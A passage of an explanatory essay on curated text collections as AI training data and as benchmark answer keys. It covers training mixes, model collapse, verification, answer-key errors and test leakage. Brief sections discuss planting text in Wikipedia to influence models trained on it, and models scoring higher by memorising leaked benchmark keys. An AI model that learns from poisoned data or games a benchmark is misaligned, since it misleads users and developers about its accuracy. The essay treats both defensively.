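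Critics could compare the captured institution with independent ones. While Croatian Wikipedia was calling Jasenovac a labour camp, the English, German, French and Spanish editions accurately described it as a concentration and extermination camp. Reporters at Balkan Insight, a regional news site, drew attention to the problem in 2018. But independent journals also gave paper mills more places to submit papers, much as an attacker could choose among many certificate authorities.

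Measures that expose manipulation can conflict with measures that protect editors. Real names would make paid editing riskier, as Sanger wants, but would also help governments and activists find volunteers they dislike. In 2025 the Foundation began hiding the internet addresses of people who edit without logging in. This protects them from strangers, but fewer people can now use those addresses to spot a coordinated campaign.

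It may be better to keep editors anonymous and stop any one group from controlling all the checks. Each small Wikipedia edition could have at least one checkuser from outside its community. Editors from neighbouring editions could also read a random sample of its most contested articles every year and report to someone who can remove administrators. The group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia could block local critics, but it would have had no power over these reviewers.

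## Curated corpora as training data

A developer who copied Croatian Wikipedia in 2019 to train a model got the article that called Jasenovac a labour camp, and later corrections to the site did not change that copy. The harm depends on the role of curated text in training, which is large relative to its volume.

### A very small part of the mix

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token, or word piece, in a very large body of text. Pew Research Center reports that English Wikipedia has 5 billion words, which is nearly 7 billion tokens at the typical English rate of roughly four tokens for every three words.

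Libraries can supply much more text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google scanned at Harvard Library. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) gathers public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, wikis and computer code. Openly licensed text is much scarcer outside English, and *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest German collection so far. All of these collections are much smaller than the training set that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

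| Collection | Tokens | Size relative to DeepSeek-V4's training set |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | about 7 billion | 0.02% |
| German Commons | 155 billion | 0.5% |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | 0.8% |
| Common Pile, before filtering | about 2 trillion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4's training set | more than 32 trillion | 100% |

The figures for Wikipedia and the Common Pile are estimates from their length.

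Developers can give a small source more weight by repeating it. Kandpal and colleagues assumed that their smaller sources were good and repeated them six times in a trillion-token training run. Wikipedia made up 6% of a research mix of only 60 billion tokens described in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

But developers don't always do this. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an unusually open American model, lists 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its textbook site Wikibooks in a mix of 5.9 trillion, or 0.04%, the same share as in the larger pool the developers drew from. They repeated mathematical web pages more than four times over but gave Wikipedia no extra weight, reasoning that small sources may have little effect in pretraining and are better kept for a later, shorter stage. Nvidia also trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in stages, on 15 trillion tokens chosen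 for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Wikipedia's influence may therefore depend more on when it is used in training than on its share of the total.

### Choosing web pages and writing exercises

Curated text also influences which web pages a model is trained on. A developer can train a small program to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, then use it to score billions of pages and discard the lowest-scoring ones. OpenAI included Wikipedia and books among the good examples when it built GPT-3. For the first Llama model, Meta's good examples were pages that Wikipedia cites, so Wikipedia volunteers' choice of sources affected which other web pages the model was trained on. Many newer filters instead select clear explanations or pages that a language model has rated as educational.

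A filter like this measures how a page reads, not whether it is true. It also may not keep out AI-written text, since a model can easily imitate an encyclopedia.

Curated corpora have a third use as source material for synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia made quiz questions from *FineWiki*, a cleaned-up copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. Software extracted factual statements from the articles, and a language model turned each one into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. Nvidia added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, and that model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.2% to 50.2%.

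That is a big gain from one small source, but Nvidia had converted SimpleQA to multiple choice, so part of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Similarly, adding questions and summaries based on court decisions, regulations and contracts raised a model's average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6% to 74.7%.

In both cases, people supplied the facts and a model put them into a form easier for another model to learn from. This gets more training value out of curated text, but a single error in an article can become the "correct" answer to several questions.

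### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well models perform when trained only on the Common Pile. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training length, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and coding but weak on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on exposure to subjects such as hobbies and sport, and to personal blogs, of which the Common Pile has few.

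The second model was trained on two trillion tokens, which required using some sources up to 16 times, and was competitive with Llama 2. But these comparisons are with models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training identical models on nine datasets. The Common Pile's training set and Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, did worse than all the curated web datasets at every model size. A third permissively licensed dataset, MixtureVitae, contains many synthetic exercises in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Its average score on 11 tests came close to that of FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, but almost entirely because of two tests that reward practice at answering questions.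 On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%.

The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 26%, barely better than guessing. The comparison therefore can't show which dataset would teach a large model the most facts.

An open licence is also poor evidence of curation. The Common Pile contains chat logs and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos as well as peer-reviewed papers. It leaves out Reuters reports, which editors check, because Reuters sells them. To measure what curators contribute, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, once with text from encyclopedias, journals and libraries and once with ordinary web pages in place of that text.

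### How model collapse works

Adding synthetic text instead of human text carries its own risk. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that careless training on model output causes irreversible defects. They called this model collapse, in which models lose accuracy and variety when trained repeatedly on earlier models' output.

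A bell curve shows the mechanism. Suppose someone measures 100 people's heights, calculates the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average), and fits a bell curve to them. They then throw away the measurements, draw 100 made-up heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. The calculated average always lies a little closer to the sample than the true average does, so the fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. With n heights in each round, the expected variance after t rounds is:

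original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. On the original curve, about one person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre stays the same, only about one in 1,000 is that far away, so there are almost no very tall or very short people left. But the centre also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

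*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance eventually falls to zero if recursive training continues. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction for the shrinkage, doesn't prevent this. The variance then rises and falls at random, but a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves it at 96% of its starting value.

Larger samples make the process much slower. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds would remove only 0.01% of the variance. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so common knowledge is in little danger, but a rare fact may appear only once or twice. Suppose a fact appears twice, and the model generates an equally large body of text that mentions everything at the right frequency on average. There is about a 14% chance that the new text never mentions that fact. If the next model is trained only on that text, it can't learn the fact,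 and neither can any of its successors. So collapse would first damage knowledge of obscure subjects, where chatbots are already weakest.

### Keeping the real data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) think the danger of model collapse has been exaggerated. In *Position*, they found eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers, so researchers can look at the same graph and disagree about whether the model collapsed. Their main objection is that many of the alarming results come from experiments that delete all old data after each round, which real developers have no reason to do.

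Shumailov's team ran a language experiment using a model with 125 million parameters and a small set of Wikipedia articles. When each new model trained on the last one's output, the error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models were clearly worse, but not useless. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has nearly 13,000 times as many parameters, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

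*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers kept the real data and added synthetic data to it. The bell curve example shows why. Suppose the person keeps the 100 real heights and every batch of made-up ones, and fits each new curve to the whole collection. Each batch makes up a smaller share of the collection than the last, so its random errors matter less. The variance of the centre's error grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. After 100 rounds, only 1% of the heights are real, but on average more than 98% of the original variance remains, and no number of further rounds would bring that average below 98%.

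This is encouraging for curators, because it suggests that a small amount of real data can stabilise a much larger collection. But in the example, each model makes new, random errors. If successive models repeat the same false claim, keeping all their output adds more copies of it.

Some theoretical work is much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that developers should use considerably less generated than original data. About a quarter of web pages now contain some AI text, and models have kept improving, so the 0.1% result can't be a good guide to ordinary practice. Models may have kept improving partly because developers filter what they collect. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce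 the risk of collapse, and favours long documents such as scientific papers.

Recent work still doesn't rule out slower damage. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that a language model's writing can stay fluent while becoming less accurate, and that earlier studies give developers no way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is safe to use. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, calls the evidence of collapse in recent models "mixed" and points out that most companies don't disclose how much synthetic text they filter out. Schaeffer and colleagues also take the threat to rare material seriously. Researchers could look for such damage by asking successive models from the same company about the same few thousand obscure facts from old reference books.

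*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of real human data as the standard remedy. That doesn't establish how much of the data needs to be curated, since human data also includes unedited forum posts.

### Checking synthetic data before using it

Developers can also use synthetic data more safely by having a person or program, called a verifier, remove bad examples. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), researchers trained a new model on 10 million unchecked answers from an older one, 50 times as many examples as the older model had learned from, and the new model still did worse. Verification improved it steadily. It overtook the older model even with a fairly poor verifier, one that scored around 0.6 on a scale where choosing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1.

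As with peer review at a journal, the verifier's value depends on how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it helps less if it has learned the same misconceptions as the model.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified data. In some settings it also beat training on all the human-written data, which weakens any claim that training data must be human-written. But in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on the same amount of filtered data in every round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round worked better, though some models still declined after very long training.

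The best use of a curated corpus is probably checking facts, because a source can be useful for checking even if it is too small to train on. A program can verify arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but it needs a reliable record to verify that a treaty was signed in 1648. One good reference work could help a developer check millions of synthetic sentences about the subjects it covers.

### Text that people plant on purpose

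Someone may also add text to a collection to influence the models trained on it. Even a small amount of planted text can affect a model trained on trillions of tokens. Public collections are vulnerable because developers are known to use them and, in Wikipedia's case, almost anyone can edit them.

Volunteers may remove planted text from Wikipedia, but a snapshot made before they do will still contain it. A developer who repeats Wikipedia several times in the training data, or turns it into quiz questions, would also give the planted text more weight than if it had appeared on an ordinary website.

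A published hash would reveal later tampering with a snapshot, but not text planted before the snapshot was taken. Developers can reduce that risk by leaving out recent changes until other editors have had time to review them, and by comparing snapshots from different dates. The resulting data is somewhat less current, which matters little for most subjects.

### Could a collection frozen before 2022 be the anchor?

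A copy of English Wikipedia from before 2022 predates ChatGPT, so it contains very little text from modern language models. The encyclopedia reached 4 billion words in 6.41 million articles in November 2021 (AmericanLemming, 2021, *Four billion words and a few numbers*). By December 2025 it had more than 5 billion words in about 7 million articles. A developer using the older version would miss at least a fifth of the words, about 8% of the articles, and four years of corrections to the rest.

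An old collection isn't always human-written either. Pew notes that bots account for much of the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia. Those bots mostly filled in templates from databases, which doesn't cause the same problems as text a chatbot makes up, but a developer who wants only human writing can't rely on a collection's date alone.

Whether a frozen copy is good enough depends on its use. It works well as a sample of human prose, because good writing from 2021 hasn't become worse with age. It is also a useful baseline for measuring change. *Organization Science*, for example, could check an AI detector for false alarms because it had abstracts from before ChatGPT.

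It is much less reliable for facts. A 2021 encyclopedia lists 30 NATO members and omits Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Researchers also find mistakes in earlier work. Hindawi announced its first large batch of retractions in September 2022, so a 2021 copy of its journals would present thousands of since-retracted papers as sound. A verifier that relied on that copy would approve synthetic text based on those papers and might reject text that correctly described them as retracted.

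In Institutional Books, drawn from Harvard's scanned collection, 89% of the volumes with usable dates come from between 1820 and 1920. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. The books are excellent evidence of what people wrote in 1890, but much of their medicine is now known to be wrong. A model can learn a lot from them if the developer keeps the dates attached.

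Wikimedia Enterprise tells developers that a dated snapshot is usually fine for pretraining, but that a system answering users needs current information. It has an interest in saying so, since it sells current information, but the advice is sound. Developers have also kept training on data from after 2022. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model designed partly for Korean, says the model's training data run to March 2026.

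A better anchor would combine a frozen copy of the sources with a current list of corrections and retractions. The copy would preserve the sources as they were before AI text became common, and developers could use the list to see which parts no longer hold. Libraries could keep the copies, and the list could include the retraction notices that journals already publish.

The collection would still need new material, or it would become outdated. To add an article from 2026, its curators would have to know whether a person had checked it, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. English Wikipedia records who changed each sentence and when, but it has no systematic record of whether anyone later compared the sentence with its source. If editors could mark claims as checked, with their username and the date, developers could give those claims more weight in training, and other editors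 could avoid rechecking them.

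## Curated corpora as answer keys for testing AI

Errors in a test's answer key matter a good deal because developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the winner. In a test with 1,000 questions, one mistake in the key takes a tenth of a percentage point off the score of every model that gets that question right. A mistaken sentence in a training set usually has less effect, because it is one among billions and the model may see the correct version elsewhere.

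To build a factual test, or benchmark, developers choose questions, settle on one answer to each using sources they trust, have other people check the answers, and write grading rules.

### From a web page to an answer key

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote them. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and a web page to support that answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct. Annotators also checked four OpenAI models' answers to each question and dropped the question unless at least one answer was wrong.

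Another annotator then answered each question without seeing the original answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the annotators had used at least two different websites between them. To test the result, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and a language model graded 56 of those answers as wrong. On inspection, 15 of the 56 were right, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 exposed faults in the test, so Wei and colleagues put the test's error rate at about 3%. In one case, Wikipedia and history.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

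This is careful work, but the 3% measures how often a third person searching the web found a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about four-fifths of the questions. If a Wikipedia article has a date wrong, all three people may copy the mistake, and the second website may have copied it too.

### Cleaning up SimpleQA

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reviewed the questions again and cut them from 4,326 to 1,000, mostly for reasons other than errors. They removed many near-duplicates, such as those among the 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They dropped another 809 questions because the sources came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. The test therefore leaves out much of the information that only those publishers provide.

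When 1,218 questions remained, the team looked for conflicts between sources and removed 145, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Some of the 145 were ambiguous rather than wrong, and the team had been favouring questions that leading models missed, which are more likely to contain mistakes.

Suppose people write 1,000 questions and get 3% of the answers wrong. Models answer 80% of the 970 sound questions correctly and are marked wrong on almost all of the 30 with faulty keys. If test developers keep only the questions that models missed, they keep 194 sound questions and about 30 faulty ones, so about 13% of the test is faulty. If the models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, that share rises to about 38%. People therefore have to check tests built this way more carefully as models improve.

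Haas and colleagues also loosened the grading of numbers. The original answer key gave 8,282 as the number of UN volunteers serving in 2019, and a model that answered 8,333 got no credit. The revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This seems fair because sources often disagree slightly about such counts, but it is odd that a question asking for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle accepts any figure within 5%.

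The best model in September 2025, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on the cleaned test, SimpleQA Verified. Models with search tools scored nearly 100. The test therefore measures how accurately a model answers without looking anything up, and a low score doesn't mean that a chatbot with web access would get the same facts wrong.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A model may also give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly but fail to give it in an account of his life. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts in isolation and within longer answers, and the two often disagreed.

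FActScore (Min et al., 2023) grades longer text. A language model splits a biography into single claims, finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and judges whether they support each claim. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. Wikipedia supports the place and year but not the number of prizes, so the sentence scores 67%. Biographies written by ChatGPT at the time scored 58%.

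This method penalizes a model for true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, and a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) reduces both problems. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, runs Google searches and judges the claim by the results. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target. With a target of 64, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 27%, while one with 80 claims, 64 of them supported, scores 89%.

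SAFE agreed with hired annotators on 72% of claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with SAFE 76 times, which is stronger evidence that the annotators were hurried than that SAFE is expert. Search results cover far more subjects than Wikipedia, but nobody has curated them, and some come from AI-written pages.

### Why guessing needs its own score

If a test counts only correct answers, a model should always guess, because a guess might be right and costs nothing. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, therefore takes off a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, with people reviewing the results. The model's instructions are to answer only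 if it is confident, and its score is:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) points on average by answering, so it should answer only if q is above 50%. Test designers can raise that threshold by increasing the penalty. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of nine points, under which a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. A newspaper's fact-checkers might prefer this stricter version.

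Scores on the AA-Omniscience benchmark improved greatly in a year. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, at 68%. The published figures imply that it gets about 22% wrong, while Carbon gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore much better at declining questions it would get wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points and neither model changed its behaviour, Carbon would score a little under 20 and Fable about −130.

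### What auditors found

The academic test MMLU covers 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers rechecked a sample of its questions by hand, looking up each question's original source where they could. They estimated that about 6.5% of questions overall contained an error, and more than half of those in virology.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a much harder test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from experts around the world, and accepted only those that leading models had failed. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, so those answers were probably wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined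 human and AI review, and that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it, each lasting less than a millisecond, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically inert. The answer is more a trick than a fact, as one might expect when contributors have to write questions that stump a machine.

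The exam's organisers replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to reject an answer, the 18% becomes 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong, but even the organisers' lower figure is high for an answer key.

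*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit so far, covers the whole exam. Outside experts examined every question, the team compared the answer key with repeated attempts by leading models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation attached to an answer, which doesn't count towards scores. Judging by how much the scores moved, the reviewers changed the wording or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

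GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on the corrected exam, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Part of that rise may be circular, because the reviewers saw the models' answers while deciding what was right. Many of the reviewers also work for Alibaba, which makes one of the model families on the leaderboard. But these factors are unlikely to account for most of the 38-point rise.

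*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning tests, used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys for 612 questions. The researchers chose most of these questions because the leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models in the study had missed them. Claude saw each question and its key but not the other models' answers. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend the key against each objection, and 125 objections held up. That is 20% of the questions examined, but the rate for the full tests must be lower because of how the questions were chosen. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

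### What label errors do to a score

Let e be the share of questions with a label error, meaning a wrong answer in the key. Let a be the share of soundly keyed questions that a model gets right, and m the share of wrongly keyed ones on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is:

a(1 − e) + me

A perfect model never repeats the key's mistakes, so it scores 1 − e. With e at 6%, roughly the figure for MMLU, the results look like this:

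| Model | Sound questions answered correctly | Key's mistakes repeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 94.0% |
| Very good | 97% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Very good, but has learned the key | 97% | 100% | 97.2% |

The model in the bottom row scores three points higher than the perfect one because it repeats errors in the key. A model can score above 94% on this test only by matching some of those errors, so a rise from 94% to 96% is not evidence that the model has become more accurate.

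Errors in the answer key also distort any study of where models fail. The very good model loses 8.8 points, six of them because the key is wrong, so most of the answers marked as mistakes would be correct. On AA-Omniscience, an error in the key lowers the score twice as much, because a right answer loses the point it should have earned and also incurs the penalty. A perfect model would score 88 with 6% of the key wrong.

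Label errors matter much less for ranking models that are well short of the ceiling. Correcting HLE left the order of the tested models almost unchanged, and so did removing the doubtful medical questions. The errors become a problem when someone wants to know how close a model is to perfect, or whether it has overtaken the experts who wrote the test.

### When the model is right and the source is wrong

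*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has learned what was in its training data. But if a model has learned from better sources and contradicts a mistaken article, the test counts that as a failure. No test built this way can show that a model is more accurate than Wikipedia, and a developer who trains a model to score higher on it will train the model to repeat Wikipedia's errors.

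Some questions have no answer that everyone would accept, so a correction can be as disputable as the answer it replaces. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because chips round numbers differently in the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, calling the rounding "engineering noise". Their answer is right in theory, but an engineer who has watched the software run might well prefer the original.

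Expert panels do best on questions that a calculation can settle. When Zhai and colleagues reviewed the HLE questions that failed the initial check, they could usually tell whether a mathematics answer was right or wrong, but they listed most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. A less demanding safeguard is to require question writers to write out full solutions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that contributors at a workshop that produced a mathematics test had to do this, and that several found mistakes in their own questions as a result.

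Putting a date in the question keeps the answer from going out of date. "Who was the US president in 1995?" will have the same answer in 2050. But a date doesn't help if historians later find that the accepted answer was wrong, so somebody still has to review the answer key.

Using several sources helps if they are independent. When sources conflict, test-makers usually delete the question. This makes grading easier, but the test then can't be used to measure how a model handles disputed facts, which readers probably need more help with. A test could instead give credit only to answers that include both dates for Nixon's retirement and the source of each.

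### Letting models challenge the key

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so several teams now use models to find questions that may have errors. The simplest method is to look for questions that nearly every model misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that this method, applied to statistics exams, found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on one exam.

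Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, finds errors in benchmark answer keys by comparing strong models with weak ones. On a sound question, stronger models choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, so when they choose it less often, the key is probably wrong. Land applied this test to the responses of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and about 95% of the 200 most suspicious keyed answers were wrong. Many of the errors came from older benchmarks, because test-makers reuse each other's questions without rechecking them, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies.

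People should still decide whether to change an answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated checker examined about 1,000 of these questions. It found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. In the rest, the correct answer was unclear or both the key and the models were wrong. Replacing the key with the models' shared answer would have introduced nearly three errors for each one it fixed.

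The models did better in the medical audit. Where at least eight of the twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the judge upheld their objection in 59 of 94 cases. But the judge was another AI model, which may share the twelve models' misconceptions. AI judges also often disagree with each other. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited labels recording which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One model confirmed 191 errors, but all three models consulted agreed on only 38 of them. Preferences are more subjective than facts, so judges of factual answers should agree more often, but a single AI auditor is still not enough.

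A challenge also can't expose a mistake that the models share with the key, because their answers match and nothing looks suspicious. To estimate how many such mistakes remain, people with access to good sources would have to check a random sample of questions, including ones where every model agrees with the key.

### When the test leaks

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. The score then partly measures memory of the test. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It scores 20% + 0.6 × 80%, or 68%, but the extra eight points won't carry over to questions from real users.

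Wrong answers in the key can reveal that a model has seen it, because a capable model otherwise has little reason to choose them. Land found that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' replies during training) agreed with the mislabelled answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land treats this as consistent with leakage or with tuning the model too closely to that benchmark, but it doesn't prove either.

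Test-makers can check for leakage by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private sets. Scale Labs holds back a private set of HLE questions for this purpose. Artificial Analysis publishes only part of AA-Omniscience, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points. Leakage doesn't seem to be inflating scores there so far.

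Another option is to keep writing new questions. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams, so examiners who need a reliable answer key for their own candidates do much of the curation. In early attempts to convert the exams, the software treated lists of conditions as the answer options, and human checkers had to catch the errors.

Keeping an answer key secret helps prevent leaks but also stops outsiders from auditing it. FutureHouse and Alibaba were able to find so many faults in HLE because its questions were public. Test-makers could keep the current questions private, publish each set when they retire it, and pay outside experts to look for mistakes in it. The error rates in the retired sets would give users some idea of how far to trust the private one.
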